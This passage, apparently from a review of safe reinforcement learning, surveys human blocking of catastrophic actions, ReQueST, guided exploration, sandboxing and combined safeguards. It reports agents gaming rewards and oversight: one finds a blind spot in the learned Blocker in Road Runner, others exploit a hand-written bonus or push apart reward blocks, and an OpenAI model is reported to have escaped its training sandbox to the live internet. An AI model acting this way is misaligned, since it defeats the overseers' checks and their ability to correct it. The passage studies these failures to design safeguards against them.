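Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block its worst actions before they took effect. They call an action catastrophic if the supervisor would not accept it even once, so there is no budget to spend. Their method, HIRL, has three steps:

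1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A neural network, the *Blocker*, learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, even if it blocks some harmless ones.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person and stays in place for good, while the game runs at full speed.

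The person watched for about four and a half hours. In Pong, where moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe, the agent learned to play well without causing any. It also caused none in Space Invaders, where shooting its own defensive barriers counted as a catastrophe. Unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

In Pong, a penalty without blocking never stopped the agent from causing catastrophes, even though Saunders and colleagues set it higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode. In theory, some finite penalty is enough to make an optimal agent avoid failure. The agent probably kept failing because it forgot what it had learned. Once it avoids the bottom of the screen, it no longer gets data from there, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned about that area. Even after the agent had mastered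 the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. With learning switched off, attempts at catastrophic actions fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent that dies at the right moment can replay part of that level and score more points. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, in a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent's death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate. Training had in effect searched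 for the Blocker's errors, as it does with errors in a learned cost model.

The time a person has to spend is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempt. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. With an agent that already behaved this well at the start, the same formula gives 110 days.

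A person therefore has to supervise for longer as the agent gets safer. If a Blocker for the delivery robot needed 120 near-accidents, a robot that always took route A would provide them in about 1,200 trips, while one that took A on 1% of its trips would need about 120,000. Saunders and colleagues suggest making the agent seek out catastrophes while a person is watching, or calling the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. Blocking also works only if the environment is slow enough for a person to react and a last-moment correction can prevent the harm.

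Later research on physical robots has tried to reduce the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several earlier methods, including ThriftyDAgger, which decides when a person should step in by how novel or risky the situation is; RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward; and HIL-SERL, which stores the person's corrections as training data. The supervisor generally still has to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps a person as a backup. Unlike the Blocker, this second agent starts intervening before it has finished learning, so the human backup matters most at the beginning.

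### What demonstrations reveal

An agent can learn from demonstrations without attempting anything dangerous itself. *Constraint inference* assumes that the demonstrators pursue a known reward within unknown constraints. If they repeatedly pass up reward, a constraint is a plausible explanation.

Suppose human couriers choose each route with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. With no route forbidden, they would take A on 87.9% of trips, B on 11.9% and C on 0.2%. If A were forbidden, they would take B on 98.2%. Each trip on B therefore multiplies the odds that A is forbidden by about 8, and three trips multiply them by about 560. The same three trips raise the odds that C is forbidden by less than 1%. Demonstrations reveal a limit only where it keeps people from something they would otherwise do, and couriers would hardly ever take C even if it were allowed.

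They also leave the budget uncertain. Couriers who always take B might have a limit on tail cost anywhere from 15 to 99. If the agent doesn't know their reward either, it can't tell whether they avoid A because the limit rules it out or because A has a low reward.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

A person can recognise a dangerous situation without being in one, so an agent could ask about situations that have never occurred. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built an algorithm on this idea called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It works as follows:

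1. Collect trajectories from the environment and train a model of where episodes start and how actions change the state. This *environment model* gives any trajectory $\tau$ a probability $p(\tau)$.
2. Generate a hypothetical trajectory by maximising $J(\tau)+\nu\log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how informative a label would be and $\nu$ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be.
3. Ask a person to label each step of it as good, neutral or unsafe.
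4. Train several neural networks on the labels and use their average prediction as the reward model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the reward model, then let the agent act by planning with both models.

ReQueST generates four types of query, because the ideal $J$, the improvement in the final agent's performance, is too hard to compute. The first type maximises disagreement between the networks, so that the answer is likely to change the reward model. The second maximises predicted reward, which exposes reward hacking before the agent can act on it. The third minimises predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that are rare in ordinary behaviour. The fourth consists of trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled.

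Reddy and colleagues tested safety in a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the corner far from the trap, and in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, although the agent had never entered one, and the final agent never entered the trap. Two other methods used labels on real trajectories from the training environment. Those trajectories rarely went near the trap, so neither method learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

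The queries with the highest predicted reward were useful too. The first ones were in the far corner, beyond the goal, because the reward model wrongly predicted that reward always increased further up and to the right. Labels on those points corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

This test measures whether ReQueST selects useful queries, but not whether it can generate dangerous states it has never seen. Reddy and colleagues wrote the environment model by hand and set $\nu$ to zero. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, including jumps the agent could never make. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries. In a second test, a car-racing game, ReQueST learned its environment model from images, but the training data came from random driving, in which the car can leave the road. Neither test combined a learned environment model with safe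 data.

### The trial with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) used that combination with people instead of simulated users. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the arena, it could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to go everywhere without falling, and produced about 15,000 trajectories for the environment model. Labelling short imagined videos took another ten person-hours. For each video, a contractor drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment, rather than choosing between three labels, and dropped the curve to the minimum whenever the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 curves were for videos of random actions, and the other 200 were for videos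 with the highest or lowest reward predicted by the first reward model.

Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary RL, depending on the size of the arena. All the falls during its training were mistakes by the contractors, who had no special incentive to be careful. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary RL on the true reward collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. An agent acting at random collected one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

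In another version of the arena, two blocks transmitted the reward, and the distance between them determined its size. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary RL agent pushed them apart, which kept its reward high, and collected almost no apples. The ReQueST agent learned its reward from curves drawn by people, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

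The agent still exploited a hand-written part of the reward. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for eating one, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

The trial also falls short of a real deployment in two ways. Rahtz and colleagues chose some settings of the reward model by checking how the agent performed in the "real" arena, which a safe method is supposed to avoid. Planning was slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for 15 seconds of play.

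### Dangers the environment model has never seen

If all the training data are safe, the environment model has to portray dangers that don't appear in them. Rahtz and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting every trajectory that contained a violation, retraining the environment model and collecting new curves. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. The model didn't need to show a fall, because the contractors could see the edge ahead and marked it as dangerous.

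Some dangers come without such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between a safe state and a broken cup. They suggest training on plastic cups and hoping that the environment model generalises.

Safe data can also mislead when accidents happen partly by chance. Suppose the delivery robot's operator records human drivers on route A and deletes the trips that ended in accidents. The environment model then predicts no accidents on A, so people label every imagined trip there as good, which is correct for the trips they see. The robot takes A and has an accident on one trip in ten. In the cliff example, safe data can show where the danger is because where the agent walks determines whether it falls. On route A, the same driving can end safely or in an accident, so deleting the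 accidents removes the evidence of danger. Records of near misses would help if the operator kept them.

Both versions of ReQueST also plan with one predicted future for each sequence of actions. Reddy and colleagues use the expected next state. Rahtz and colleagues train their model to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible futures. A pedestrian who steps out on one trip in ten would appear in that average as a faint blur. To limit the CVaR of cost, the agent would need a model that samples different futures in proportion to their probability.

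More queries won't fix these problems, because ReQueST measures disagreement between reward models and generates every query from a single environment model. If the environment model leaves out a hazard, no query will include it, so disagreement between the reward models won't reveal it. The agent plans with the same environment model, so its plans won't account for the hazard either. Planning for uncertain rewards doesn't solve this, because the missing information is about what will happen, not what people want.

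People also have to recognise the danger. Rahtz and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect for current tasks, but warn that future systems may find ways to tamper with their own training that no person would notice.

### Choosing what to ask

People can also answer questions about real states in several ways, some of which take more effort than others. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose which kind of feedback to request, such as having a person approve an action, rank two actions, correct the robot as it acts, or demonstrate a safe action. Their example is an indoor robot whose reward doesn't mention vases, even though breaking one is a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe one on a hard floor.

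The robot groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers differed most from its predictions. It then picks the format $f$ that maximises

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the effort it takes, $t$ is the round of questions, and $n_f$ is how often the robot has received that format. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain, but it measures how far the robot's predictions differ from the feedback after learning from it, so a smaller value is better. The square root favours formats the robot has rarely received. Suppose people provide corrections 80% of the time, with $C(f)=4$ and $V_f=0.1$, and approvals 90% of the time, with $C(f)=1$ and $V_f=0.5$. Corrections score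 $0.8/0.4=2$ and approvals score $0.9/0.5=1.8$, so the robot asks for corrections if it has received both equally often.

The formula includes human effort but not danger. A person can approve or rank actions that the robot hasn't taken, whereas corrections require the robot to follow its original policy until someone stops it, as in HIRL. An operator could account for the danger by adding expected harm to $C(f)$.

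Each format also has its own limitations. When a demonstrated action differs from what the robot would have done, the robot labels its own action as harmful. If a courier demonstrated B to a robot that was about to take C, the robot would label C as harmful even though it is the safest route. Before it receives any feedback, the robot treats all its actions as free of side effects, which is the opposite of a cautious prior. Anand and Saisubramanian report that the method learned efficiently in four simulated environments, but they assume that all feedback is immediate and accurate.

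### Restricting the environment instead

An AI agent that works on a computer can do harm in too many ways for people to label in advance, such as by deleting files, sending messages or breaking into other systems, so no one has a complete cost function. Developers can instead limit what the agent can reach. In the MDP, they remove transitions to dangerous states rather than penalizing them, so they have to know where harm could occur but not how bad each instance would be.

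Training in an isolated environment keeps a model away from dangerous states only if the model can't get out. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model training on a search task with a stored copy of the web got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, a structured argument that the training run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further.

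During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed training at the beginning of October, after tightening its security and barring internet access for frontier training.

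In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Research models train in isolated environments, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. This resembles Saunders and colleagues' advice to seek out catastrophes under supervision, and it addresses the failure in Road Runner, where the agent found the gap before the researchers did. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. That limits the damage from an escape, but an agent that acts once a second could take 35 more actions first, so a halt is too slow to block a single action the way the human supervisor did in Pong.

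Restricting the environment keeps the agent away from danger but does not teach it what is dangerous. A model trained only on a stored copy of the web has never affected a live website, so its training provides no direct evidence of how it would behave if it could. OpenAI therefore still has to test the model's alignment and monitor it closely once its own staff start using it.

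## Using all four in one training process

An isolated environment protects the outside world during training, but it doesn't give the agent a good objective or limit its worst behaviour after release. Each of the four approaches leaves gaps like this, which is the main reason to combine them. Several systems combine three of the approaches, but nobody appears to have tested all four together, only the separate parts.

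### The order of assembly

Wachi and colleagues divide constrained RL into two stages, in which the designer first formulates the problem and then picks an algorithm to solve it. With all four approaches, the work expands to six steps:

1. People judge examples of behaviour, separately for usefulness and harm. They can judge imagined behaviour, as in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, so nobody has to cause harm to get an example of it. If people overlook a harm, every later step overlooks it too.
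2. The developer fits reward and cost functions to the judgements and keeps a range of plausible ones. Errors in the cost functions affect the budget, the rules for exploration and the final test.
3. The developer chooses a risk measure and a budget, in the units of the learned cost. If the budget limits the mean when the worry is rare accidents, training and testing will both accept a dangerous policy.
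4. The developer restricts data collection, using the cost functions, the budget and a policy that is already safe. If the restrictions are too tight, the training data will never show that a better policy is also safe.
5. The agent trains on these data. Training favours policies whose cost the models underestimate, so the finished policy can be worse than the models' average accuracy suggests.
6. The developer runs the finished policy on fresh episodes and compares its cost with the budget. This catches a policy that did well only on its training data. It doesn't catch an error in the cost functions unless people also judge some of the new episodes.

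The link between steps 2 and 3 is easy to get wrong, because a cost function can rank behaviour correctly and still give the wrong average. Suppose the learned cost of an accident on route A is 40 instead of 100. An accident still ranks worse than a trip on B, which costs 15, so comparisons between trips don't easily reveal the mistake. But the mean cost of A falls from 10 to 4, so a robot with a budget of 5 would take A every time.

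Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this kind of error is systematic. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a symmetric distribution of costs, while real costs often have a long upper tail because one failure leads to another. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to fail again soon.

Li and colleagues' remedy changes how the cost model learns from safety labels. For a trajectory labelled unsafe, the usual loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$, where $\hat C$ is the learned cost and zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe. They use $-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$ instead, which pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories further above zero. They prove that unsafe trajectories then get higher costs at every stage of training, and report better safety and reward than earlier methods. The proof doesn't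 show that the costs are correct, so $\delta$ is in effect another safety margin, and the developer can set it too high.

Step 6 takes many episodes if the limit is on the tail of the cost distribution. Suppose the robot mixes routes A and C. To keep the 10% CVaR of its cost at or below 25, it can have accidents on at most 2.5% of trips. Even if it has none during testing, it needs 119 fresh trips to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is within that limit.

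Repeating the safety test makes it less reliable. If a developer tests ten unsafe policies and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The guarantee in Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF covers a single test, so a developer who retrains after a failure needs new test data and a stricter standard.

### A guide for the new learner

Step 4 needs a safe policy to start from, and many algorithms assume that the developer has one. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train such a policy, called the *guide*, before the task is known. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory that provides the cost signal but no task reward, and where violations do no real harm. A guide that hardly moved would be safe but useless, so it is rewarded for the distance it covers at each step and for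 varying its actions. A Lagrange multiplier limits its mean cost.

Once the task is known, a new policy, the *student*, learns it in the real environment:

1. The student controls the start of every episode.
2. As soon as it incurs any cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
3. The student trains on a mixture of its own steps (75%) and the guide's (25%), with weights that correct for the guide's different choices.
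4. In addition to the task reward and the usual penalty on cost, the student receives $\lambda\log\pi_g(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_g$ is the guide's policy and $\lambda$ is the student's current multiplier.

The extra term favours actions the guide would be likely to choose. When the student is over budget, $\lambda$ rises and the student imitates the guide more closely. When the student is safe, $\lambda$ falls and the student concentrates on the task.

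Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs of each. Each unsafe step added 1 to the episode's cost, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The table compares the method with two standard algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, that learned from scratch.

| Task | Obstacles | Budget | Learning from scratch | Learning with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One fixed hazard | 5 | Over budget at first, safe later | Within budget throughout |
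| Semi-dynamic | Four fixed hazards and four vases | 8 | Over budget at first, safe later | Within budget throughout |
| Dynamic | Eight hazards and a vase, in new places each episode | 25 | Never safe | Within budget throughout |

The method needs both policies to collect data. In the static task, the student exceeded the budget early in training when it collected all the data. Training was safe when only the guide collected data, but the student never learned a good safe policy. The standard algorithms also exceeded the budget when they were pre-trained without the task reward and then trained on the real task.

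The guide can wait until the first cost to take over in these tasks because the budget allows several unsafe steps. This would not help on route A, where the first cost is the accident itself. The results also leave out any harm the guide does during its own training. Yang and colleagues prove that the guide stays safe in the real task if its training environment reproduces everything that affects cost and has a budget no higher than the real one. A simulator without ice would not meet this condition for a robot that has to work in winter.

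*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that hands control to a safe policy before the harm occurs. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and letting the safe policy finish the episode. If the total is below the budget, the learner may act, and otherwise the safe policy takes over. If the delivery robot has used 9 of its budget of 25, it may take an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 18.

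The agent trains in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of the return the safe policy would have earned, so it does better only by finding safe behaviour with a higher return. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They assume the initial policy is safe under every version of the environment the agent considers plausible.

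Yang's thesis includes both the guide and WCSAC, the tail-constrained algorithm, so it covers risk aversion, constraints and safe exploration. But it tests the two methods separately, and the guide limits only the mean cost. To combine them, Yang suggests adjusting the guide's multiplier according to the CVaR of its actual, undiscounted costs, and giving the underlying SAC-Lagrangian algorithm a critic that predicts the full cost distribution. The thesis leaves the experiments and proofs to future work.

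### How close other systems come

In *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns a model of the environment that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It then plans to do the task well and explore informative states, while keeping the CVaR of a known safety cost within a limit.

These aims can conflict because an agent that avoids dangerous states has little data about them, so a bonus for visiting uncertain states draws it towards danger. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues instead use a bonus that measures how much a prediction would change if they removed one training example. This bonus is small far from the existing data, so the agent explores near states it already knows, which are mostly safe if the tail limit is working. They report far fewer violations than with earlier methods, but the agent starts without a safe policy and has no safety guarantee during training.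 McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC also lacks this guarantee.

The closest system to all four lacks only risk aversion. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* learns from human judgements and keeps every policy it runs within its limits, with high probability. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

$$J(\pi)+\eta\sum_i\log m_i(\pi),$$

where $m_i(\pi)$ is the margin by which the policy satisfies limit $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. The logarithm falls steeply as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy back before it reaches the limit. A Lagrange multiplier reacts only after a violation. For the delivery robot with a budget of 5 and a choice between A and C, setting $\eta=0.6$ reduces the share of trips on A from 50% to 40%. The mean cost is then 4, and the mean reward falls from 7 to 6.4.

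The algorithm estimates each margin from people's judgements and subtracts an allowance for error. It also keeps each update small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

In a test with a small language model, ZO-LBPG stayed within its limit throughout three runs and raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies during training exceeded the limit. Its policies within the limit still averaged 2.86, so ZO-LBPG traded some helpfulness for safety during training.

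The experiment used Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models to simulate human judges. Real people couldn't have made all the judgements, because each update used about 524,000 yes-or-no answers, or 157 million over a run of 300 updates. According to the method's theoretical bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of judgements by about 256. The method also constrains only the mean cost, not the tail of the cost distribution.

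### When every safeguard removes an option

To see how the safeguards act together, suppose the delivery robot has to choose a single route, and there is still a 20% chance that the designer would mind the damage to the paving on route B.

| Safeguards | Route | Expected reward | Reward if the designer minds the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 | 10 |
| Tail limit on cost | B | 5 | −7 |
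| Tail limit and risk aversion over reward hypotheses | C | 4 | 4 |
| Tail limit, risk aversion and an answer from the designer | B or C | 7.2 | 4 |

Only C remains after applying both the tail limit and risk aversion over the reward hypotheses. Each safeguard protects against a different harm, and C may be the right choice given what the robot knows.

Caution is harder to justify when several margins guard against the same harm. Suppose the paving is no longer a concern. The cost model adds 20% to the tail cost of B to allow for its errors, which raises it from 15 to 18. The algorithm adds another 20% for limited data, which raises it to 21.6, and the operator lowers the limit from 25 to 20 as a precaution. The robot now rejects B and earns 4 instead of 8, although B's true tail cost is well within the original limit. With any two of these margins, the robot could still have chosen B, so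 it's hard to say which one is too strict.

Adding the margins makes sense only if all the errors are likely to occur together. If three errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, three separate 95% margins add up to 1.73 times the margin needed for 95% confidence in the total. A developer can avoid this oversized margin by carrying the uncertainty through every step and applying one margin at the end. But the errors may not be independent. For example, a harm that all raters overlook affects both the cost model and the budget.

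Replacing a constraint with one that is easier to optimise can also add caution. Wachi and colleagues describe methods that limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Meeting the new limit guarantees meeting the original one, because the expected number is never smaller than the probability. But if an agent spends an average of ten steps in an unsafe area once it enters, a limit of 0.1 expected unsafe steps lets it enter in only 1% of episodes, while the original limit would allow 10%.

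Yang measured how an overcautious guide affects a student agent on two navigation tasks. Training was safe with a very safe guide that explored little, but the student performed worse than an agent that learned from scratch. The student soon earned high rewards with a guide that explored widely and ignored safety, but it was hardly safer than an agent without a guide. A guide trained both to explore and to be safe led to high rewards and safe training.

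Developers can also loosen the cost limit early in training. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) starts with a higher limit because a strict one can prevent the agent from finding rewarding behaviour to imitate. Many early episodes exceed the intended limit, so this approach is better suited to training in a simulator than on real streets.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Limits that are reasonable separately can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the operator also requires the 20% CVaR of reward, taken over the reward hypotheses, to be at least 6. Route A meets this requirement but breaks the tail limit, while B and C meet the tail limit but fall short of 6. Randomising between routes doesn't help, because the best mixture within the tail limit, which takes A on a quarter of trips and C on the rest, reaches only 5.5.

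A linear programming solver can report that a small problem has no solution, but a multiplier method usually can't, because slow training and impossible limits both produce a persistent violation. Yang expects Lagrangian methods to keep raising the penalties on conflicting limits, and says they may settle on a policy that breaks some of them. HC-RLHF doesn't return a model that fails its test, but a "No Solution Found" result doesn't show whether the limits conflict or training went badly.

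The operator should therefore decide in advance which limit to relax. Otherwise the choice depends on details such as the multipliers' step sizes.

### Asking instead of adding a margin

Another margin can only remove policies, so it can't raise the best reward available to the robot. An answer from the designer can, because it changes what the robot knows. If the robot asks about the damage on route B, there is an 80% chance that it learns that the damage doesn't matter. It then takes B and earns 8. Otherwise it takes C and earns 4. The expected reward is

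$$0.8\times 8+0.2\times 4=7.2,$$

compared with 4 for the cautious robot that doesn't ask. The robot never earns less than 4 under either hypothesis, so it loses none of the protection that caution gave it. One answer covers every later trip, so the question is worth an expected 3.2 per trip for as long as the robot works there.

The answer can also resolve a conflict between limits. If the damage doesn't matter, B meets both the tail limit and the required reward of 6. If it does, the operator must still relax one of the two limits.

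The designer's answer helps only if it is reliable enough for the robot to act on. If the designer is right 90% of the time, the robot takes B after a favourable answer, and its expected reward is 6.66. If the designer is right only 80% of the time, B's CVaR after a favourable answer is about 3.6, which is less than C's 4, so the robot takes C whatever the designer says. A robot that maximised its mean reward under the same tail limit would earn 6.12 with these less reliable answers, so too much caution can make useful information worthless.

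*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses a similar calculation to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot estimates the value of each possible question and asks the most valuable one only if its value exceeds a threshold. The limits affect these values. A question about the paving on route A would be worth nothing to the delivery robot, because the tail limit rules out A whatever the answer. The budget chosen in step 3 therefore affects which judgements are worth gathering in step 1, and a developer may have to go through the steps more than once.

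### The six pairings

A system that uses all four approaches contains six pairs of them, and each pair can fail even if the others work.

| Pairing | What it gains | How it fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective specification and risk aversion | The agent doesn't rely on a single guess about the intended reward | No hypothesis includes the real objection, or caution leaves only poor options | More varied hypotheses and questions to the designer |
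| Objective specification and constraints | A gain in usefulness can't justify unlimited harm | The policy exploits errors in the learned cost | Human judgements of the finished policy's behaviour, and a margin for errors in the cost model |
| Objective specification and safe exploration | The agent learns what is dangerous without causing harm | The imagined or restricted environment leaves out a hazard | Records of near misses, and supervised tests that search for gaps |
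| Risk aversion and constraints | The limit covers rare, severe episodes | Training settles on a poor policy, or too few bad episodes are available to estimate the tail | The cost so far in the agent's state, and more test episodes |
| Risk aversion and safe exploration | The agent can treat bad luck differently from ignorance | The agent avoids whatever it hasn't tried, or does harm while exploring optimistically | A separate exploration policy, like the one McCarthy and colleagues use, kept to a simulator |
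| Constraints and safe exploration | Costs stay within budget during training | The agent has no safe policy to start from, or can't reach a better one without breaking the limit | A guide trained in a simulator, which takes over before the budget runs out |
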